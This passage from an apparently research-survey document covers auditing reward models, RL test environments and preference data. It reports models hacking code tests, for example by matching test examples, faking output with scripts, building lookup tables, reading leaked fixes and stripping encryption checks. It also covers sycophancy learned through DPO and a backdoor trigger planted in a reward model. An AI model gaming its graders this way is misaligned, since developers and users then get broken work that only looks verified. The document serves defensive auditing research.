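*G* is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. *C* is the cosine between two directions in activation space, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then *G* is 2. If *C* is 0.9, *S* is 0.2, and the Hacker's answer seems good for the usual reasons. If *C* is 0.1, *S* is 1.8, and the answer scores well for some other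 reason. An answer that is excellent in a new way might also look suspicious.

After this contest, the Auditor's verdict reduces the reward in ordinary training to *r* · *A*^γ. On answers with similarly high scores, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average *A* of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer at the first value keeps 79% of its reward and an answer at the second keeps 4%. (The scores have to be positive, because shrinking a negative score would raise it.) These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

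| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Reward reduced by the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Helpfulness was almost the same as with the ordinary reward, and the share of coding problems solved rose slightly. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers produced a good part of the improvement, so searching for exploits helped even without the Auditor.

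The Auditor's accuracy is less clear. Beigi and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.82 in one evaluation. In another, its error rates were between 4% and 9%. Those rates would require an AUROC of at least 0.85 on every task, so some sets of examples must have been harder for it than others. An Auditor trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on length, as did one trained on length and tested on sycophancy, but transfer to or from code was weak, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62. The method also can't be expected to catch faults in the preference data. If raters like flattery, a flattering answer lies in the preferred direction and *C* is high.

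*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses activations to look for rankings that flip when the meaning stays the same. The researchers paraphrased pairs of answers, appended phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe", or, for a reward model with a planted backdoor, added a trigger word to the prompt. They kept the cases where the change reversed a correct ranking. A sparse autoencoder then broke the activations for each answer into features, and a small classifier used the differences between the two answers' features to tell changed pairs from unchanged ones.

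The classifier was right 92% to 95% of the time on paraphrases of harmlessness data across four reward models. On raw activations, the same classifier was right 51% to 56% of the time, little better than guessing. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the comparison did not include any that left the ranking intact, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

The errors were harder to repair than to detect. A learned correction to the score restored the right ranking for 81% of the pairs with appended phrases on one Llama-based reward model, but only 21% of the paraphrased pairs. It also reversed 4% to 6% of the rankings that had been correct.

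### Corrections that move the bias

A developer who finds a bias will want to remove it, but the correction can push the policy towards something else. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against a strong reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in the answer. They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of each:

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
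| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of being right | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. One likely reason is that hedges make answers longer. At λ = 8, an eight-token "I'm not sure, but I think" lowers the score by 0.64 points, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have considered the correction a success.

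Auditing the corrected reward model would not have helped either. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or went too far. They construct four starting models that share one reward model, one correction and one set of audit answers. Every audit therefore gives the same result for all four, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set. After optimisation, the correction succeeds cleanly for one model. For another, it improves the answers but shifts some of the bias to a different feature. It makes the other two worse, one by moving the bias and the other by overcorrecting.

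Averages over prompts can mislead in the same way. One published fix reduced the average correlation between score and length across a whole dataset from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones compared during training, four leading reward models now penalised length. For three of them, this negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation had been.

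Developers can check for substitution by briefly optimising a policy against the corrected reward model, or by picking the answer it scores highest from several, and then measuring quality and other likely biases in the output. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. The check requires part of a training run and covers only the features the developer measures.

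### Clean results on a biased system

Two tests for what sounds like the same bias can give different results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and studied five closely, including ArmoRM. Given pairs of sentences that differed only in using "he" or "she", ArmoRM scored the female version higher 51% of the time, which is almost perfectly neutral. On another dataset, where a sentence continues with either a gender stereotype or its opposite, it scored the stereotype higher in about 67% of pairs, the highest rate of the five. A model can score both pronouns about equally and still favor stereotypes, so a developer who ran only the first test would have missed this bias.

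Aggregate scores hid biases too. Skywork, another of the five, scored the stereotype higher in 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral. But the figure was 64% for gender and 40% for religion, and these biases, along with smaller ones on profession and race, roughly cancelled out. The prompt's wording also affected the results. On the pronoun test, Skywork scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, but adding an explicit instruction to the prompt reduced this to 61%.

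Even a reward model with no bias towards a feature can reinforce it if the policy's better answers tend to have that feature. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers tended to mention "AI". A reward model trained on preference data from that model learned to reward the word itself. When two answers were otherwise alike, it scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of 1,000 pairs. Optimisation raised the share of answers with the word from 19% to 100%. A paired audit would have caught this bias. But four independent reward models scored answers without the word higher in the same test. Using them to select among the model's answers still increased the word's use, because the answers with "AI" were better. Hahm and colleagues engineered this link between the word and quality, and whether such links arise in ordinary training is an open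 question.

### Preferences nobody thinks to test

Auditing a reward model catches a failure only if it shows up as a scoring preference and somebody thinks to test for it. Some failures do not show up as scoring preferences. A model can learn the wrong goal from correct scores, or give in to a jailbreak unlike anything in its training. Other faults lie in graders that are not reward models, such as executable tests.

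The second condition is hard to meet because auditors usually work from a list. *BiasReducer* (2026) corrects reward models for seven predefined attributes, chosen because earlier studies had found biases related to features such as length, formatting, confidence and agreement. A list based on earlier findings would not have included goblins.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, try to work without a preset list of behaviours to test. A language model reads two answers, sees which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes specific behaviours that might explain the difference. The researchers then test whether adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer raises its score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers its score. Across three reward models, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests. Smaller models that the researchers trained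 on the outcomes of such tests reached 38% to 48%. More than half of the proposals therefore failed, though clumsy rewrites may account for some of the failures.

Someone still has to judge which of the confirmed preferences are faults, because a reward model should have some preferences, such as for clear and correct answers. The method can also find only differences that appear in the answers it receives. If none of those answers mentions goblins, the language model is unlikely to propose a preference about them.

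## Auditing the tests and environments that grade reinforcement learning

When a model learns to program by reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from tests instead of a reward model. An auditor can read the tests, run them and try to pass them with incorrect code, so their faults are easier to demonstrate than a reward model's.

A typical task starts from a real bug report. The developer takes a copy of the software from just before its maintainers fixed the bug, puts it in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and gives the model the report. The model reads the code, runs commands and submits a patch (a set of edits). The environment then runs tests. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is gone, while others check that everything else still works. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

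Training compares several attempts at the same task. In a simple version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, attempt *i* has the advantage

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*

where *R*ᵢ is its reward and *R̄* the average reward of the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 8 of 16 attempts pass, each of the 8 gets +0.5. If the task is so hard that only one attempt passes, and it does so with a wrong patch, that attempt gets +0.94 and the 15 honest failures get −0.06 each. A wrong patch that passes therefore has the most influence on the tasks the model can't yet solve.

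*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The bug report concerned binary data that reached Django in an object called a memoryview. The correct fix converts the object to the bytes it contains. A wrong patch returned the word "memoryview" for every such object and passed because the test's example contained that word. A model rewarded for this patch learns to match the test's example and leave the bug in place.

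### Comparing patches with a correct fix

Rajan published the audit in June 2026 and revised it heavily by November. It covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the bug report, the tests the fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the correct patch. For each task, it wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran 127 patches, and 25 of them passed, across 14 tasks.

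Some of those 25 were correct, because the attacker had reproduced the real fix despite its instructions. To find them, Rajan first compared the text of each passing patch with the correct one, ignoring spaces and comments. For each remaining task, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the correct patch. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently. Three of the 14 tasks dropped out, leaving 11 hackable tasks out of 49, or 22.4%.

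Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, with and without the excerpt from the correct patch:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only inputs that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the correct patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends not only on the tests but also on how capable the attacker is, what it can see, how often it tries and which differences count as errors. Over its three runs with the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) at least once. A rate of zero would mean only that one attacker had failed. A model in training normally can't see the correct patch, so the last row may be the most realistic, although training gives the model many more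 attempts. The sample also comes from only two projects and is small enough that the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 13% to 36%.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attack 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the tests, and 323 of the tasks (16%) proved hackable. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines, without setting up the display. The lower rate doesn't show that these tests are better than those in SWE-bench Verified, because the attackers here had less information.

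### Wrong fixes in real training data

Hackability measures what tests permit. To see what tests had rewarded, Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers fine-tuned it on records of agents at work, called trajectories, and kept only those whose patches passed the tests.

When Rajan ran these patches beside the correct fixes, 530 behaved differently on some input, including 169 that differed on an input the bug report described. No person labelled any of the cases. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 wrong (6.9% of the 873 patches), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 others wrong, so the rate is 6.4% counting only patches that both models judged wrong and 10.5% counting those that either did.

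Some of these patches were worse than a failed repair. One removed the encryption and signature checks from a service that issues login tokens. Another detected the random numbers used in the test and looked up the answers in a prewritten table. In two other public training sets, Rajan found rates of 5.4% and 2.3%. Both are well below the hackability rates, presumably because most of the agents were trying to fix the bug.

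### Repairs that reject the right answer

The repair is to add a test that the wrong patch fails, but the correct patch must pass it, or training will penalize correct work. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote such tests for Rajan, and of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. One required a function meant to encode HTML characters to decode them.

A language-model judge wasn't a reliable substitute for running the tests. In 92 cases, it predicted that a test would block its target patch. Rajan could check 61 of these predictions by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. After Rajan discarded tests that failed on the correct patch, 16 of the remaining 42 predictions (38%) were still wrong because the tests accepted both the correct patch and the target patch. In one run, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed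 only one. The June version of the audit had relied on such verdicts and claimed nine repairs out of 11.

Rajan's later work checked every repair by execution, which gave much better results. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data, the procedure produced a test that the correct patch passes and the wrong one fails.

The model calls were cheap. Rajan paid $14.36 for the attacks and comparison scripts on SWE-bench Verified, $3.60 for the repair run that discarded faulty tests, and $45.88 for the comparison scripts on the 873 training patches, or about five cents per patch. These figures exclude labour and the computing time for running the tests. Labour can cost more. Rajan reports that the maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or 33 minutes per task in the full set. Rajan then attacked 100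 tasks from the repaired version, and 23 were still hackable.

Zhong and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and repair with three language-model agents. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the tests to block it, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that the new tests still accept legitimate work. The hacker then attacks again. The hacker can read the tests, which partly compensates for its using a weaker model than future attackers will have. On KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing fast code for graphics processors, the success rate of a stronger attacker that could not read the tests fell from 76% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, it fell only from 39% to 17%.

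The solver matters because a test that accepts one correct answer may still be strict enough to reject others. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved money by replacing the solver with a reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and nobody noticed at first because the reference solution didn't use it. In a follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), the hacker reads the latest version of the tests after each accepted repair. According to Rajan, this reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

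### Audits inside training runs

Two developers have described how they audited their own training. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) covers two models whose reinforcement learning consisted mainly of programming tasks. Before training, an agent attempted each coding task four times. A second agent judged whether each patch was correct and compared its verdict with the reward. A wrong patch with a reward of 1 suggested a missing test, and a correct patch with a reward of 0 suggested a test that was too strict.

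Many of the hacks Xiaomi found let a model get a correct patch without working it out. Asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, a model installed a newer version of pytest and read the fix in its source code. Comparing the patch with a reference wouldn't expose this, so an auditor has to read what the model did. Xiaomi removed later versions of the code from the sandboxes, cut off the network and had a "hack agent" search for remaining leaks. The agent kept finding new leaks after cleanups, so Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent found none in any environment.

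During training, a grading model compared attempts at the same task and set an attempt's reward to zero when it confirmed that the attempt depended on a leaked answer. Xiaomi states that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 per step. The true rate could be higher, because the figure excludes hacks that the grader missed. Grading accounted for about $330,000, or 12.7%, of the $2.6 million spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model. That cost includes ranking working patches by quality as well as checking for hacks.

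In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. During the run, they made 305 fixes in 114 of the environments' code repositories. Every one to three days, they searched 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs of trouble, such as many sessions with identical scores. They also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what they really did.

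The most common form of reward hacking they found relied on leaked answers. In 60 environments, error messages or feedback revealed the reference answer, the marking scheme or the names of hidden tests. Many of the other fixes dealt with crashes and broken tasks, so 305 is not a count of hacks. Some leaks were in environments that other developers had released. In 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the solution was still on the main branch of the code. The released tasks may differ from those Xiaomi used in its run, but a developer who downloads an environment evidently needs to audit it again.

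Some faults are easy to find with trivial submissions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another coding model, requires that the reference solution pass each task and that doing nothing fail it. Zarov and colleagues also recommend testing constant answers. One of their environments asked for an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program earned 75% of the best genuine interpreter's score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

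### Why one audit is not enough

An audit goes out of date as the policy improves. The hackability of Rajan's 49 tasks more than doubled when a newer Claude model attacked them, and a model in training can improve in the same way. Training also involves far more attempts than an audit. Suppose the policy finds a certain exploit in 1% of its attempts at a task. The exploit would have about a 4% chance of appearing in an audit of four attempts and about a 15% chance of appearing in a single training group of 16. If it is the only success in its group, it gets the large advantage calculated above, and training makes it more common.

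Harder tasks also seem to make hacking more likely. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, so that a simple program could detect when a model used them. For most of the five models and three games tested, hacking became more common as the games became harder. Forbidding it in the prompt reduced it but did not stop it. Developers who give an improving model harder tasks should probably expect more attempts to cheat.

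Blocking one exploit may also just lead the policy to use another. Zarov and colleagues removed later versions of the code from a set of bug-fixing tasks. In 24 of the 66 sessions audited afterwards, the policy had downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

In a more elaborate case, an environment required agents to write a C compiler from scratch. The test programs were in the sandbox, so the environment also graded each compiler on copies with renamed variables and different spacing, to catch memorised answers. One agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and built a table that looked up their outputs while ignoring variable names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Rewriting the constants and adding redundant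 brackets made the table miss 98.6% of the programs. Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of fault were first discovered in training, not code review.

### Does training on leaky tests do harm?

The strongest evidence against spending heavily on test audits comes from an experiment that Rajan cites. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. The reward came from the original tests (about three per task) in one condition and from a different, much larger set (about 105 per task) in the other. Both conditions used the same tasks, computing power and random seeds, and each had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

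On new tasks, the pass rate of the models trained with the stricter tests was only 0.20 percentage points higher. The 90% confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.74, is well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang set beforehand. The results for two other small models were also within the margin.

The original tests rewarded errors. Zhang examined 2,821 programs from the first model, all of which passed the original tests but failed the stricter set, and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points without a matching gain on new tasks. But the share of wrong programs among those rewarded didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. This suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for exploits. A small audit of 16 answers per task from the untrained model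 predicted well which tasks would reward errors (a rank correlation of 0.80), although replacing the tests brought little benefit.

The result gives a developer good reason not to spend much on better tests if they care only about average coding ability and train small models briefly on short tasks. It provides little evidence about safety, because Zhang measured how often programs passed tests on new tasks, not whether the models became more willing to cheat or deceive. The wrong programs looked like honest mistakes, and the models wrote short functions instead of exploring a sandbox where they could find answers or tamper with files. The experiment also did not test whether learned cheating spreads to other kinds of misbehaviour.

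The size of the incentive to cheat probably matters as well. In the compiler environment, cheating earned more than four times the best honest score. The crude, consistent faults in Yan and Hewitt's rewards also led to frequent hacking. A developer with little time should therefore look first for exploits that score higher than honest work, and worry less about tests that occasionally accept an honest mistake.

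### When there is no correct answer to compare with

These audits assume that running code or comparing it with a reference can show whether it behaves correctly. Even for bug fixes, this is only partly true, because a patch that differs from the reference may still be a valid fix. Execution found 169 training patches that differed from the reference on an input described in the bug report, but a language model had to judge which differences mattered. Rajan's first reviewer model judged 91 of the 169 patches to be harmless, and 15 of those followed the bug report more closely than the reference did.

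Scientific results are easier to check when the right answer is a number or a table. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran them through the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and one of these gave full reward even when the main values weren't numbers. Rajan could repair four of the five, but the last needed an expert to decide how much error to allow.

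Much of what people want from a model, such as the right amount of praise for a user's poem, has no reference answer to test against. Xiaomi also trained its models to design websites and prepare professional documents, and graded much of this work with written criteria and language-model judges. An auditor can check whether the judges agree, but *MiMo-V2.6* acknowledges that agreement doesn't prove the criteria are right. These judges can also have the same kinds of bias as reward models.

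An environment can also lack a reward it should have. Zarov and colleagues put their model in scenarios where agents discovered wrongdoing or received harmful instructions. The agents almost always refused to take part, before and after training, but in two of the three scenarios they became less likely to report the problem to a human. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting, although they did not test that explanation. If they are right, none of their 305 fixes could have prevented the decline, because there was no faulty reward to correct.

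## Auditing training data

With supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), an auditor has only the examples to inspect. The simplest approach is to search for bad ones, as OpenAI did when it looked for goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Another approach, data attribution, ranks the training examples by how much they seem to have contributed to a particular behaviour of the trained model. The auditor can also test the dataset as a whole by training copies of the model on different versions of it. Wang and colleagues did this when they trained GPT-4o on right and wrong answers to the same questions.

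Auditors can search the data in a single pass, even before training, but they have to know what a bad example looks like. Attribution doesn't require that knowledge, although it usually requires a trained model that already shows the behaviour. Training models on different versions of the data gives the best evidence about causes, but each version requires its own training run.

### Tracing a behaviour to preference pairs

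In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developer, AllenAI, also publishes its training data and checkpoints saved during training. Before DPO, the model refused nearly all harmful requests. After DPO, it answered some of them if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On test prompts of this kind, 7.6% of its responses were harmful.

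To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that showed the change. For each prompt *p* they took a harmful response *r*₁ from the model after DPO and a harmless response *r*₀ from the checkpoint before it. They ran both responses through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations at layer 20 over each response, and subtracted:

*v* = *ā*(*p*, *r*₁) − *ā*(*p*, *r*₀)

The average of the 150 differences is a direction that represents the new behaviour. Every preference pair *d* has a direction too, from its rejected response to its chosen one:

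*v*_d = *ā*(*p*_d, *r*⁺) − *ā*(*p*_d, *r*⁻)

The pair's score is the cosine between its difference and the behaviour's direction. If the behaviour's direction is (2, 1), a pair with the difference (4, 3) scores 0.98 and probably encouraged the behaviour. A pair with (−1, 2) scores 0, and one with (−2, −1) scores −1 and probably discouraged it. The direction is much like a linear probe, but the auditor applies it to training data instead of live requests.

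Most of the highest-scoring pairs had a harmful request, a chosen response that complied and a rejected response that refused. In one, the user wanted a medieval insult for someone called Tobi, and the insult had beaten the refusal. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the DPO training from the earlier checkpoint:

| Change to the 378,341 pairs | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
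| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 that a gradient method ranks highest | 5.8% |
| Remove the 30,000 that a language-model judge ranks highest | 3.6% |
| Remove the 30,000 that the activation method ranks highest | 2.9% |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those same 30,000 | 1.7% |
| Remove all pairs involving four source models | 1.2% |

The gradient method estimates how much each pair moved the weights towards the behaviour, while the judge compares how toxic the two responses are. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge, not counting the retraining. But when Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, the judge's choices worked better than the activation method's (3.5% against 5.1%), so reading the data would have been fairly effective in this case. Some of the smaller differences may be noise between training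 runs, since removing 12,000 random pairs gave 8.2%.

The best result came from auditing the source of the data. Twenty language models had written the responses, and some had written an unusually large share of the chosen responses in the top-ranked pairs. Removing everything from four of these models reduced harmful responses by 85%, compared with 63% for removing 30,000 pairs. However, the four had written the chosen response in at least 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, so this removed far more data. Removing it did not appear to hurt mathematics performance, whereas swapping the labels lowered the score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2%.

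Xiao and Aranguri had found the behaviour itself by comparing many ordinary prompts with many preference pairs and clustering the similarities. One cluster showed the model learning to use bold type, another to give longer replies to greetings, and a third contained harmful requests it had begun to answer. A person still has to read the clusters and notice which ones matter.

### Screening data with persona vectors

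Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, can be used to screen data before training. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a written description of a trait such as sycophancy. It then finds the trait's direction by subtraction, as Lu and colleagues did for the Assistant Axis. According to Xiao and Aranguri, the projection of training data onto such a vector correlates strongly with how much the trait changes after fine-tuning, so a developer could set aside a dataset that projects far along the vector for an unwanted trait. The screen covers only traits somebody has thought to describe, and it measures what the examples contain, which may not be what a model learns from them.

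### Sycophancy from neutral data

The preference data for OLMo 3 7B contained no obvious sycophancy but made the model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and 11 objections such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

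A search of the multi-turn conversations in the preference data found no examples of a model abandoning a correct answer, which would have been the obvious explanation. These conversations made up only 4% of the data, and the search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. A language-model judge then checked all the pairs for agreement with the user's views and found it in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false claim by the user, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. A person reading these examples would expect them to make the model less sycophantic.

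Half of the preference data came from a recipe called delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one. OLMo 3's developers used Qwen3-32B as the strong model and Qwen3-0.6B as the weak one. Nobody compares the two responses, because the recipe is based on the assumption that the strong model's response is better.

A short calculation shows what such labels reward. Let *p*_C(*y*) and *p*_R(*y*) be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected teachers write response *y*. For two responses whose labels are hidden, the probability that *y*₁ is the chosen one is

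*P*(*y*₁ chosen) = *p*_C(*y*₁)*p*_R(*y*₂) / [*p*_C(*y*₁)*p*_R(*y*₂) + *p*_C(*y*₂)*p*_R(*y*₁)]

This equals σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)), where *r*(*y*) = ln(*p*_C(*y*) / *p*_R(*y*)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore high for anything the chosen teacher writes more often than the rejected teacher does, including the chosen teacher's bad habits.

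Blank and colleagues reasoned that the reward for giving in should be roughly ln(*s*_C / *s*_R), where *s*_C and *s*_R are the rates at which the two teachers give in. Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%, so the log-ratio is

ln(13.6 / 0.6) ≈ ln 22.7 ≈ 3.1

Reversing the labels changes it to −3.1. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on the delta-learning pairs alone and reported a sycophancy rate of 35% with the original labels (38.1% in their detailed results) and 0.6% with reversed labels.

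They also trained models on responses from other pairs of teachers to the same prompts. Across 15 models, the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's sycophancy (R² = 0.76). These are some of the pairs:

| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Log-ratio | Student gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | +2.2 | 36.5% |
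| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | +0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |

A student trained with DPO can become far more sycophantic than either of its teachers. Qwen3-14B, the chosen teacher, gave in less often than the student, OLMo, did before DPO. OLMo's rate still reached 36.5% after training because the other teacher almost never gave in. An auditor who tested only Qwen3-14B would have seen no cause for concern.

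Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the log-ratio might partly reflect a difference in size. The OLMo 2 teachers help separate the two explanations because the smaller one is more sycophantic. Choosing the smaller model's responses raised the student's sycophancy, and choosing the larger model's did not. But the last two rows go against the log-ratio's prediction. The student became more sycophantic when Qwen3-14B was the chosen teacher, although Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less than Qwen3-4B. Something else about stronger teachers, perhaps the quality or style of their answers, probably matters too.

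The derivation also has a gap, because it covers only responses to the prompts in the data, and those prompts almost never include a user who objects. Blank and colleagues show that the difference between the teachers carries over to conversations where the user does object, but they don't show how ordinary answers convey it.

### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues tried Xiao and Aranguri's attribution method on the sycophancy, but removing up to 60,000 pairs had little effect. They took the activations for the sycophantic answers from the model after DPO, a variant that Xiao and Aranguri had found captured the behaviour less well in their own problem. But another method, which looked for pairs whose chosen response becomes relatively more likely when the model is told to yield to social pressure, also failed. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less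 than three percentage points more than training on 25,000 random ones. Fel and colleagues also removed suspicious pairs from OLMo 3's data to little effect, but had more success by changing what the model relied on.

These failures make sense if each pair contributes a tiny amount. Suppose the chosen response exceeds the rejected one on some feature by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen response then has more of the feature in only 50.4% of pairs, so no reader could pick out the pairs responsible. Over 125,000 pairs, however, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.003, which puts it more than three standard errors from zero. Training can pick up this difference because it combines the effects of all the pairs.

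The effect of dataset size supports this explanation. The student gave in 14.3% of the time after training on a random sample of 10,000 delta-learning pairs, 17.9% after 20,000 and 31.1% after 75,000. The last figure is about the same as for the model AllenAI released, so a filter would have to remove a very large part of the data to noticeably lower the rate.

Auditing the data's origin avoids this problem. Before generating any training data, a developer can put the 1,000 questions and 11 objections to both teachers, in 11,000 short conversations per teacher, and calculate the log-ratio. If the ratio is high, the developer can choose teachers with similar rates or take responses from many models. In the other half of OLMo 3's main preference data, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 21.1%. Reversing the labels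 is not a solution, because it lowered the student's score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 39%, partly by making its answers so wordy that they were cut off.

The origin of the responses also mattered more than the prompts in a second model, Tülu 3 8B, which has a different base model. Its rate fell from 11.4% before DPO to 7.0% after DPO with the official data. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had the two Qwen teachers write the responses, the rate rose to 27.0%.

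### Where sycophancy enters training

In other research, preference training played a much smaller role in sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and a third open model, SmolLM3 3B, after every major stage of training, using one benchmark of factual questions, one of opinions and one of personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

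The two studies share two models at the same checkpoints, so their results are directly comparable:

| Test | OLMo 3 7B, before and after DPO | Tülu 3 8B, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues: user objects without giving another answer | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Blank and colleagues: user names a wrong answer | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
| Yang and colleagues: user argues for a wrong answer | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
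| Yang and colleagues: user states an opinion | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Yang and colleagues: user asks for advice | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

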